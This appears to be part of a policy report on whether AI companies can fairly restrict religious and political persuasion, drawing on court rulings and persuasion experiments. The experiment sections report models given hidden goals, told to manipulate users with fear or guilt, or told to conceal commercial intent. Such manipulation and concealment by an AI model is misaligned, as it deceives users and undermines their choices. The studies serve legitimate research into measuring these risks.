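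Suppose an AI company banned all religious persuasion and said that it had merely excluded a subject. A secular charity could still use the company's model to tell the widow that grief is easier to bear with other people, but a church could not use it to tell her that prayer would help. Both letters are about grief, so the ban would remove one kind of answer to a question that everyone else could discuss, even if it applied equally to every faith and to atheism.

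### Buses that carry only commercial ads

Public transit agencies have faced the choice most like an AI company's. Many sell advertising space to shops but refuse ads for causes. Unlike OpenAI, they are government bodies, so they have to respect the First Amendment. Courts usually classify the ad space as a nonpublic forum, meaning government property not open for general debate. An agency may then exclude subjects if the exclusion is reasonable and doesn't favor a viewpoint.

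The Supreme Court upheld one such policy in *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974). An Ohio city refused to sell ad space inside its transit vehicles to a candidate for the state legislature. Four justices thought the city could limit itself to less controversial ads, and William O. Douglas cast the deciding fifth vote because passengers could not escape the message. The city did accept ads from churches, so its policy resembled OpenAI's usage policies, which exclude campaigns but allow shops and churches. However, no church was involved in the case, and the justices did not have to explain why a city could treat churches and campaigns differently.

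WMATA, the transit authority in Washington, D.C., later excluded religion as well. It had received complaints almost every month about ads, including one that criticized the Catholic Church's position on condoms. Security officials also worried that a proposed cartoon of the Prophet Muhammad would provoke violence. In 2015 WMATA stopped accepting political, religious and advocacy ads, and its Guideline 12 barred any ad that would "promote or oppose any religion, religious practice or belief".

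Two years later, the Archdiocese of Washington tried to buy space for an ad showing shepherds, a bright star, a web address and the words "Find the Perfect Gift", but WMATA refused. In *Archdiocese of Washington v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority*, Judge Rogers (2018) upheld the refusal for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. She reasoned that the earlier cases involved schools and a university that had invited discussion of a wide range of subjects, while WMATA had opened a narrow space for selling things. A store's Christmas ad encourages people to shop there and takes no position on how to observe Christmas, just as a McDonald's ad takes no position on whether eating beef is right.

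Rogers also thought a broad category protected religion from officials. Because Guideline 12 covered attacks on religion too, nobody at WMATA had to decide whether the condom ad or the Christmas ad was more offensive. She warned that if the archdiocese won, WMATA would have to accept ads that disparaged religious beliefs. A religious organization could still advertise as long as the ad was not itself religious. WMATA had accepted a Salvation Army ad that asked for donations without religious imagery, and it said it would also accept "Please give to Catholic Charities".

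The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, reached the opposite result a year later in *Northeastern Pennsylvania Freethought Society v. County of Lackawanna Transit System* (2019). An association of atheists wanted to run a bus ad in Lackawanna County with the word "Atheists", its name and its website. The transit system, COLTS, rejected the ad three times but accepted a version without the word "Atheists". The majority held that COLTS's ad policy discriminated by viewpoint because it let secular associations, but not atheist or religious ones, say on buses that they existed and welcomed members.

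"Religion is not only a subject," the majority wrote, because believers see countless other issues through it. The majority gave the example of a Catholic diocese that could run an ad saying "Consider Adoption" only if it left out its religious reason. The majority also found little evidence for the danger COLTS feared. COLTS could not name a single argument on its buses that an ad had caused, and the only rider complaints in the record were about its refusal to run the atheists' ad.

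The two courts disagreed about how much the breadth of the space matters. Rogers relied on WMATA's space being narrow. The Third Circuit thought breadth was irrelevant as long as the space was open to the speaker's subject. It doubted that a space defined only by what it excludes could ever be narrow enough to shut out religious perspectives.

A drafting tool is open to far more subjects than the side of a bus. People use ChatGPT to write about death, marriage, drinking and how to raise children, so a company that excluded religious persuasion would be silencing religious views on subjects it already allowed. Even Rogers's reasoning therefore gives little support to a "no religion" clause in a usage policy. That reasoning fits OpenAI's advertising rules better, since most of the ads they allow sell something.

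### Later rulings

The Supreme Court declined to hear the archdiocese's case in 2020. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had sat on the appeals panel when it heard the arguments, took no part. In a statement in *Archdiocese of Washington v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority*, Justice Gorsuch (2020) wrote that WMATA would gladly have run the same picture with the Macy's web address. He thought WMATA could refuse all ads, or limit its space to subjects on which religious views are rare, but could not accept Christmas as a subject and then exclude religious views of it. Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined the statement, which has no legal force.

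A Florida case showed how hard it is to apply a ban on religious ads. The transit agency in Tampa, HART, barred ads that "primarily promote a religious faith or religious organization". It rejected a synagogue's ad for an ice-skating party called Chanukah on Ice, then offered to run it if the synagogue removed the image of the menorah and every use of the word "menorah". An official later testified that if the agency had known more about Judaism, he would have asked the synagogue to remove the dreidel too.

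In *Young Israel of Tampa, Inc. v. Hillsborough Area Regional Transit Authority* (HART), Judge Jordan (2024), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, struck down HART's policy against religious ads because it defined neither "religious" nor "primarily promote" and gave employees no guidance. HART had told a Catholic hospital to advertise under its parent company's name but let a Catholic university use its own. One HART official would have refused an ad for reading the Bible but accepted one for the Book of Mormon, which he didn't know was scripture. Jordan left open whether a clearer policy would discriminate by viewpoint.

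A language model would recognize the Book of Mormon and the dreidel, and would probably apply a rule more consistently than HART's staff did. It would not solve the problem Judge Kevin Newsom raised in a separate opinion in the same case. Newsom doubted that anyone could define religion well enough. A test based on belief in a god would exclude many Buddhists, and one based on sacred texts or formal creeds would exclude other traditions. He also wondered what separates religion from philosophies such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism. Anyone enforcing a usage policy on religious persuasion would have to decide whether it covers customers who promote meditation, humanism or a self-improvement course.

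Newsom thought a ban on "promoting" religion was plainly one-sided because it left people free to attack religion. WMATA's wording, "promote or oppose", avoids that fault. But he was also skeptical of treating every restriction on religious speech as viewpoint-based. By that logic, a ban on political ads would discriminate against political views on gas prices if it allowed commercial views on the same subject, yet the Supreme Court has accepted bans on political ads. His comparison suggests that an AI company that restricts politics but exempts religion cannot rely on the distinction between subject and viewpoint alone to explain the difference.

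In October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear HART's case too (Religion Clause, *U.S. Supreme Court Opens New Term with Cert. Denials; Red Mass Yesterday*, 2024), so the appeals courts still disagree. A group of states had urged the justices to take the case, complaining in a brief published by the Alaska Department of Law (2024) that transit agencies were treating religious speech as a vice and grouping it with pornography.

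WMATA's policy is also back in court. WallBuilders, a Texas group that stresses the religious foundations of the United States, sued over two rejected ads. In May 2024 a federal judge blocked WMATA's rule against ads on issues with "varying opinions" because the agency had never defined the phrase. But according to Religion Clause (2024), she followed the D.C. Circuit's precedent and left Guideline 12 in force. In January 2026 the group's lawyers asked for a final ruling against both rules, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *WallBuilders v. WMATA*. They point out that WMATA has run ads for *The Book of Mormon*, a musical that mocks the Mormon Church, despite its ban on ads that oppose a religion.

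### Bearing witness and improper proselytism

How someone tried to make a convert matters more directly in European human rights law. Greece made proselytism a crime in the 1930s. Its law covered attempts to undermine another person's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of the person's inexperience, trust, need, "low intellect" or naivety. In 1986, Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness whom police had arrested more than sixty times, visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor in Crete and discussed religion with her. The cantor told the police, and a Greek court sentenced Kokkinakis to prison.

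In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Kokkinakis by six votes to three. It distinguished bearing Christian witness, which it considered an essential part of a believer's mission, from improper proselytism. Improper proselytism could include offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had mostly repeated the words of the law without explaining what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

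The Court did not strike down the Greek law or fully define improper proselytism. Judge Martens would have gone further. In a partly dissenting opinion, he argued that a state should assume adults can decide their own beliefs, so it should not protect them from missionaries except in special situations where it owes them particular care.

In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert airmen under their command and several civilians. The European Court of Human Rights let Greece punish them for approaching the airmen, because a subordinate may find it hard to rebuff an officer or leave a conversation the officer has started. But it held that Greece could not punish them for approaching the civilians. One civilian was distressed over the breakdown of her marriage, but the Court found no proof that she needed special protection or that the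 officers had put improper pressure on her, and it noted that she had later been able to leave their church.

By that standard, the church's letter to the widow would probably be lawful. Her grief alone would not make it improper, and a stranger has no authority over her. The result could change if the writer were her employer, or if he told her that she would see her husband again only if she joined the church.

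A state may have more freedom to restrict religious advertising than to restrict conversation. In the 1990s an Irish pastor, Roy Murphy, wanted a local radio station to announce a video about the evidence for Christ's resurrection. Irish law banned broadcast ads with a religious or political aim. In *Murphy v. Ireland* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban, although the ad was not insulting. The court accepted that religion was divisive in Ireland, that broadcasting was a powerful medium, and that allowing paid religious ads would favor the largest and richest church. Murphy could still advertise in newspapers and hold public meetings.

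Ireland had by then relaxed its ban to allow notices of religious events that did not discuss the merits of the religion. An AI company that adopted this rule would let the church tell the widow when its bereavement group meets but not why she should believe. The rule is fairly easy to apply, though it excludes what the church cares about most.

### India's conversion laws

India's constitution protects the right to "profess, practise and propagate religion". In *Rev. Stainislaus v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1977), the Indian Supreme Court held that this right covers spreading a religion's teachings but does not include a right to convert someone else. The court upheld two early state laws against conversion by force, fraud or inducement. Other states have since passed similar laws, and the newer ones are much stricter.

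| Term | How state laws define it |
|---|---|
| Force | A show of force or a threat of injury. Odisha's 1967 law includes threats of "divine displeasure" and of expulsion from a community. |
| Fraud | Misrepresentation or other deception. The 2021 law in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, includes impersonation by a false name or religious symbol. |
| Allurement | Gifts, money or other material benefits. Uttar Pradesh adds jobs, free education at a reputed religious school, a "better lifestyle" and divine displeasure. |

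Many missionaries would find it hard to avoid breaking these laws. A preacher who sincerely warns that unbelievers will go to hell may be threatening divine displeasure. A church that runs a good free school may be offering an allurement, even if it runs the school for other reasons. If an AI company copied these definitions, its model would have to treat a central doctrine of several religions as a threat.

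Uttar Pradesh also requires people who want to convert to notify a district official 60 days in advance, and the police then investigate their reasons. An accused person must prove that a conversion was lawful. Returning to one's immediate previous religion does not count as conversion, so a Hindu group may offer a new Christian money to return to Hinduism, while a pastor who offered him money to become Christian could go to prison. Because of this exemption, a law that appears to regulate conduct partly regulates viewpoint.

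Police have mainly used the laws against Christians who hold prayer meetings and Muslim men in relationships with Hindu women. In October 2025, in *Rajendra Bihari Lal v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, the Supreme Court threw out several cases that accused Christians, including university officials, of organizing mass conversions. It found that the person who filed the first complaint had no legal right to do so at the time, and that some of the witness statements were nearly identical. Uttar Pradesh amended the law in 2024 to let anyone file a complaint and raised the maximum sentence to life imprisonment.

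Defenders of the laws say they protect freedom of conscience. Missionaries have often worked among Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, and among poor tribal communities, where a job or medical treatment can be hard to refuse. Defenders argue that a conversion made under that pressure is not a free choice and that mass conversions can cause violence between communities. Critics reply that ordinary criminal law already punishes threats and fraud. They argue that the broad definitions and the notice requirement deter voluntary conversions, and that the laws treat poor people as unable to judge a religion for themselves.

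High courts in some states have suspended or struck down parts of these laws, including notice requirements. Challenges to several of the laws have been before the Supreme Court since 2020. In September 2025 the Court asked the states to respond to requests that it suspend the laws while it considers whether they are constitutional.

The concern about poverty is reasonable, and the European Court shares it. The laws differ mostly in what a prosecutor must show. After *Kokkinakis*, a Greek court has to identify the improper pressure in a particular conversation, whereas in Uttar Pradesh the accused has to show that there was none. An AI company that wanted to prevent exploitative conversion could likewise look for pressure in a particular request or treat every attempt to convert a poor or grieving person as suspect.

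### Four factors and an AI speaker

In his 1999 article *Proselytism and the Freedom to Change Religion in International Human Rights Law*, the human rights lawyer Tad Stahnke identified four factors that bear on whether a state may restrict an attempt to convert someone: the power of the source, the vulnerability of the target, the place, and the nature of the exchange. He had human missionaries in mind, so each factor needs some adjustment for AI systems.

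An AI model has no military rank and cannot punish anyone, but it can put pressure on people when whoever deploys it has power over them. Suppose a refugee shelter's chatbot helps residents with asylum forms and also suggests a Bible class. A resident may suspect that her application depends on attending, which would put her in much the same position as the Greek airmen, even if the chatbot never mentions a penalty. Someone who relies on a general chatbot for advice may also give its opinions extra weight, but she can ignore them without losing anything.

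Vulnerability is harder to judge because a model may have too little information about a person or a great deal. A missionary at the door can see that the person who answers is confused or in tears, but a model drafting a letter has only what the customer typed. A chatbot that has talked with a lonely man every night for months may have more information about his weaknesses than any visiting preacher could, which makes exploitation easier but also gives the company a better chance to detect it.

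The place matters mainly because it affects whether people can get away. The passengers in *Lehman* could not leave the bus without giving up their ride. A letter is easy to throw out, and a user can usually close a chat window. But a patient who must use a hospital's chatbot to get instructions for her medicine is closer to a bus passenger. The hospital should probably not let the chatbot recommend a faith or a candidate to her. It also matters whether the listener agreed to hear the message, as the men in New Haven did and as a user does by asking a chatbot for arguments.

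The last factor, the nature of the exchange, covers lies, threats and benefits. A chatbot cannot hand out rice, but it can tell people about a church's free meals. It can also provide company at any hour, a benefit that Indian legislators did not have in mind in 1967. If a church's chatbot acted as a friend to a lonely woman and then responded coldly whenever she missed a service, it would be using its company as an inducement and the loss of that company as a threat.

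Power, vulnerability and place are not specific to religion. An officer who pressed his airmen to join a party or buy life insurance would be abusing the same authority, and a company could write one rule on these three factors for every kind of persuasion. The exchange of benefits is different, because societies accept different benefits in different domains. A bank may give new customers a toaster, but a candidate who gives voters one in return for their votes is committing a crime. Clinics sometimes pay people small sums to get vaccinated, and many people approve. People still dispute whether a church may feed people in the hope that they will join. A company that wanted one rule about inducements would first have to decide which of these customs to follow.

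## Does AI persuade equally well about politics, products, health and religion?

Experiments show that AI can change people's political opinions, steer them toward particular products and, in some trials, get more of them vaccinated. They don't show that AI persuades best about politics, the only one of the four domains in which OpenAI bans honest mass persuasion. When researchers at Google DeepMind compared public policy, finance and health using the same method, AI had its largest effect on investment choices. There is too little evidence on religion to rank it against the others.

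### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

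Reading a 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o also persuaded people, moving them by about 7 points, but a conversation with the same model was 41% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the conversations remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or what looked like facts. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But this instruction also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under it, compared with 78% under the others.

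The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If so, a rule against falsehood would make AI persuasion more honest but leave most of its persuasive power.

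Rand and other researchers also tested chatbots during three national elections, randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US sample was 2,306 people, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

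Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They also describe a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, in which the chatbots moved people by 10 points or more. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by 2024, but many had probably thought little about psychedelics. A customer promoting a ballot measure may therefore have an easier job than one promoting a presidential candidate.

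Newer models can beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved people 4.6 points more. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write short replies at human speed and compared it with debaters who had extra coaching.

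Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

### Does tailoring help?

The experiments give only weak support to the customer with 500 names, who hopes that personal details will make his letters more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and, in some versions, their age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

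*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 study of 900 people, seemed to show a much larger benefit. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people moved toward its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. An 81.2% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of winning someone over to about 64%, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people.

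The comparison with a human also doesn't show how much the personal information contributed, because GPT-4 might have done well without it. The difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without the information was not statistically significant, according to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The study had originally reported a significant difference because of a calculation error. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

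*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages that AI tailored to readers' psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The political experiments mostly tailored messages to details such as age, party and existing opinions. A letter that mentions a widow's loss could persuade her far more than one tailored to her age, or it could repel her.

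### From opinions to actions

People may change their opinions without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults for two studies. Some talked with an AI that promoted a cause such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

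Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it came last of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An experiment that measures only opinions would therefore miss whether AI gets a campaign's own supporters to act, which is much of what a campaign wants from it.

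AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money for charity. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and asked whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21, but roughly four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. OpenAI's campaigning ban doesn't cover charity appeals like this one.

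### Steering a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% did. A chatbot that only listed them first did little better than the search page, so active promotion mattered much more than position.

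Only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told it to hide its intentions, that fell to 15%, and 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book. When the sponsored books were labeled and people were warned in advance, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%. A disclosure rule may still be worth having because people are entitled to know who is paying, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to protect their choices.

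The large effect may partly reflect low stakes, since someone who wants a detective novel may not mind much which one she gets. The chatbot changed which book people picked, but there was no sign that it made them value the book more. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book, only about a third kept the book, and the chatbot's persuasion made no significant difference. After participants learned which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs.

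The experiment also tested a chatbot shop assistant for people who already want a book, so it doesn't show how many people would buy a meal subscription because of an unsolicited email.

### Getting people vaccinated

Some health trials count vaccinations instead of opinions. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports on 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China, where most families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. The vaccine protects against a virus that can cause cancer. Parents in half of the 180 school classes used a chatbot for two weeks, while the rest received the usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group.

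In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other parents, so health professionals may have done some of the persuading. A company that judged the chatbot only by its conversations would miss any influence those consultations had.

*A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* reports that the chatbot raised COVID-19 vaccinations by 1.56 percentage points compared with no message. This more than tripled the rate, because fewer than 1 in 100 people in the control group got vaccinated. In percentage points, the rise is much smaller than the political results. The chatbot also did better than a one-way reminder. Either kind of message can help people who already want the vaccine to get it, without changing their beliefs.

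Chatbots can also backfire, even when used for a good cause. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* describes trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in early 2022. The 2,045 participants were responsible for children or older people who were unvaccinated or behind on their doses. In Thailand, fewer chatbot users than non-users lost confidence that the vaccine worked for children. But among people responsible for children in Hong Kong, 26% of chatbot users became less willing to accept vaccination, compared with 12% of non-users. The trials provide little evidence about what current models could do, because the chatbots predate ChatGPT.

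### One method, three domains

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used nearly the same method in three domains, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, two fictional investment funds or two fictional health supplements. Some participants talked with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

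Compared with the cards, AI was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. The researchers concluded that results in one domain did not strongly predict results in the others, so a model that is weak at selling supplements may still be effective at winning votes.

Suppose 500 people in each domain start out against the option the sender favors. The table applies the study's results, rounded to whole percentages, from the version in which the researchers told the model to manipulate.

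| Domain | Switch after reading the cards | Switch after talking to the AI | Extra people who switch with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 155 (31%) | 245 (49%) | 90 |
| Finance | 175 (35%) | 325 (65%) | 150 |
| Health | 230 (46%) | 275 (55%) | 45 |

AI won over more people in health than in public policy, 275 compared with 245. But its gain over the cards was only half as large in health, because the health cards were unusually persuasive. The researchers had presented them as reviews from a focus group, which people may have trusted more than the search results and analysts' opinions on the other cards. If the health cards had worked only as well as the finance cards, 175 people would have switched after reading them. AI's 275 would then have been a gain of 100, and health would have ranked above public policy.

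The results for behavior were weaker. In finance, 62% of people staked bonus money on their choice after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In public policy, 40% were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34%. In health, 11% gave up bonus money to try a supplement, compared with 10%, which was not a significant difference.

Health may also have come last because of Google's safeguards. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other domains, and the researchers suspect that safety training made its responses duller. If so, the low result doesn't mean people are hard to manipulate about their health, and it would be a poor reason to remove those safeguards. The health task also resembled selling a product more than promoting a vaccine.

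Telling the model to manipulate people often made little difference to how well it persuaded them. In the policy conversations, 30% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked for one, compared with 9% when they gave it only the hidden goal. It changed people's minds about equally well in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. If a company perfectly enforced a rule against manipulation, its model might therefore still persuade people almost as well as before.

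### Why the other results can't be ranked

The other experiments differ in far more than their subject.

| Domain | What the researchers counted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Average movement on a 100-point scale | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points |
| Politics | People who signed a real petition | A neutral conversation with AI | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more |
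| Shopping | People who chose a sponsored book | A search page | 61.2% against 22.4% |
| Health | Girls vaccinated or booked in China | Usual care | 7.1% against 1.8% |

The ranking depends on whether we compare percentage-point gains or proportional increases. The shopping chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 39 percentage points, while the corresponding share for the vaccine chatbot rose by only 5. But the vaccine chatbot's share almost quadrupled, while the shopping chatbot's not quite tripled. The 9.4 points in politics are a different measure, an average change that could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It doesn't show how many people changed sides.

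People also start with opinions of different strength. A reader who has never heard of either of two novels has no opinion to give up by taking a chatbot's advice, while a parent who distrusts vaccines does. Strength of opinion also varies within politics. Chatbots moved American voters by less than 4 points and Canadian and Polish voters by about 10, a range too wide for a single figure for "political persuasion" to mean much.

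*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying any effect size from the debate and election experiments to health. Those experiments show that a model can adapt its arguments and change people's judgment, even when they have settled views. The size of the effect on any other subject has to be tested separately.

### The missing evidence on religion

Two searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no trial testing whether AI can change someone's religious beliefs or affiliation. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, since scholars of religion often publish in journals outside the archive.

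The closest studies on religion don't measure whether AI changes people's beliefs. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examines how models answer people who feel drawn to another faith. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) draws on users' accounts in online discussions. One Christian wrote, "I feel like I'm starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God." Others used chatbots to criticize religious doctrines and treated the answers as a logical authority. These accounts show that people take religious questions to chatbots, but they can't show whether the answers changed their beliefs or whether those beliefs were already changing.

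People may trust a machine less about religion. In a 2023 paper, the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared robot and human preachers at a Buddhist temple and a Taoist temple. Worshippers found the robots less credible, and those who heard a robot preach showed less religious commitment than those who heard a human. This might not apply to the widow's letter, because a human signs it and it doesn't mention that a model wrote it.

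Experiments on conspiracy theories are also relevant because believers can be hard to dissuade. Waldron describes a study in which AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracies even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. But *Just the Facts* (2026) suggests that part of this effect may have come from the order of the questions. In the original experiments, participants explained their evidence for a conspiracy just before they rated their belief in it, which could have raised the starting score. A study of religious persuasion would have the same problem if it asked participants to defend their faith just before measuring it.

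Religion also differs from conspiracy theories because a conspiracy theory usually makes claims about events, which evidence can contradict. AI changes opinions most effectively with many checkable facts, and there are few such facts about whether God exists. AI might be more persuasive about a church's finances or the history of its scriptures, which could help people trying to talk others out of a religion as much as those trying to bring them in.

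Even if AI could convert people, a short opinion test might miss it. In 1965, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described how people joined a small religious movement in California. Converts typically became close to members before they fully accepted the group's teachings, and they had weak or no ties to people outside it. If conversion often works this way, the most powerful line in the widow's letter may be the invitation to the Thursday bereavement group. A survey taken right after she read the letter would show no change in her beliefs, but attending the group for a year might change them.

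A useful trial would have to follow people for months and record their friendships and religious attendance as well as their beliefs. It would be expensive, and an ethics committee might reject it because researchers can't easily restore a lost faith or friendship, whereas they can correct a false claim about tax policy at the end of a session.

### Is AI's effectiveness a reason to single out politics?

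If an AI company restricted persuasion wherever AI was most effective, its restrictions would extend beyond politics. The shopping chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books, without most of them noticing, and Gemini's added persuasive effect was larger in finance than in public policy. The company would still have reason to include politics, because AI conversations change opinions more than ordinary political ads do, and a little of the effect can last for months.

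OpenAI could still argue that elections have higher stakes, since even a 2-point effect several months later might decide a close referendum. But that argument depends on the importance of what elections decide, not on AI being especially good at persuading voters.

The experiments give the most reason to worry about chatbots that hold long conversations with voters, which OpenAI's campaigning ban covers. They give less support to the Model Spec's rule against tailored political arguments, because a general argument would probably persuade almost as well. Both kinds of argument would have weaker effects outside an experiment, because participants are paid to read them and voters can ignore them.

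Researchers have now answered much of OpenAI's original question about personalized persuasion for politics, but have barely begun to study it for religion. If uncertainty about AI's effects still justified a ban, it would now justify restricting religious persuasion more than political persuasion.

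## Is viewpoint neutrality coherent, and can an AI company achieve it?

An AI company can be neutral in the sense of giving every side the same permissions and quality of help, but not in the sense of leaving every side equally successful, because almost any rule helps some causes more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested how evenly their models handle American politics, and recent models do fairly well. Neither test compares how well a model argues for different religions.

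### Four kinds of neutrality

Philosophers developed the main theories of neutrality to address how governments should treat people with different "conceptions of the good", meaning views about what makes a life worth living, such as a religion. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes John Rawls's suggestion that a neutral state does nothing intended to favor one such view over another. The paper argues that the same principles apply to AI developers.

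Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* separates four things neutrality could require. One, neutrality of aim, forbids a policy meant to make an outlook more or less successful. Another, neutrality of justification, forbids a policy whose basic reason is a judgment about an outlook's value. A company that set out to weaken a small church because a big advertiser disliked it would violate neutrality of aim but not neutrality of justification, since its reason would be money.

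Patten thinks these two versions permit too much. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion the official one because they expect this to increase citizens' respect for the state. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true, so their intentions look neutral, but the policy plainly favors one religion. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, made a similar objection.

Neutrality of effect requires that a policy not make one outlook more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless other policies offset the advantage. Patten objects that hardly any policy passes this test. He follows Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) in pointing out that even basic liberties fail it, because boring and unpopular ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave. Liberals don't think anyone owes those ways of life compensation.

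Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which means comparing what a policy gives each side. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Softball players use it every week, but there are too few cricketers for a game. The town has still treated the two sports equally, because it gave both the same right to the field.

A company may not owe anyone viewpoint neutrality. Patten says that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply to individuals in the same way. An AI company falls somewhere between the two. It can't tax or jail anyone, but customers would have few alternatives if every leading developer refused to help the same cause.

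### A cap on bulk letters

Suppose an AI company limits every customer to 100 unsolicited letters a month because people have complained about crowded inboxes. A chapel and a temple in the same town each have 300 members. The chapel seeks converts, and one in 200 people it writes to joins. The temple's religion does not seek converts, so the temple writes only to invite neighbors to its festivals. These numbers are invented.

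| | Chapel | Temple |
|---|---|---|
| Letters it wants to send each month | 2,000 | 40 |
| Letters it may send under the cap | 100 | 40 |
| New members from letters in a year, without the cap | 120 | 0 |
| New members from letters in a year, with the cap | 6 | 0 |

If nobody leaves or dies, the chapel ends the year with 306 members under the cap instead of 420, and the temple has 300 either way. The company did not intend this result, and its reason for the cap, crowded inboxes, involves no opinion of either religion. The cap is therefore neutral in aim and justification but very unequal in effect.

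The cap also burdens the chapel in a way that membership figures don't measure. Patten, adapting a distinction of Raz's, separates how many followers an outlook has from how easily they can live by it. If the chapel's members believe God commands them to spread their faith, the cap restricts their religious practice even if the extra letters would have converted no one.

Whether the cap treats the two congregations equally depends on what we count. Each may send 100 letters, just as each sport may use the field. But suppose the company lets customers write unlimited newsletters to their own members, and the temple relies on newsletters. The chapel could then say that the company has restricted only letters to strangers, the kind of writing the chapel depends on. This complaint is similar to objecting that a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 25% and those used in another at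 15%, which Patten would call unequal treatment. The company could answer that it limits letters to strangers because the recipients did not ask for them, whoever the sender is.

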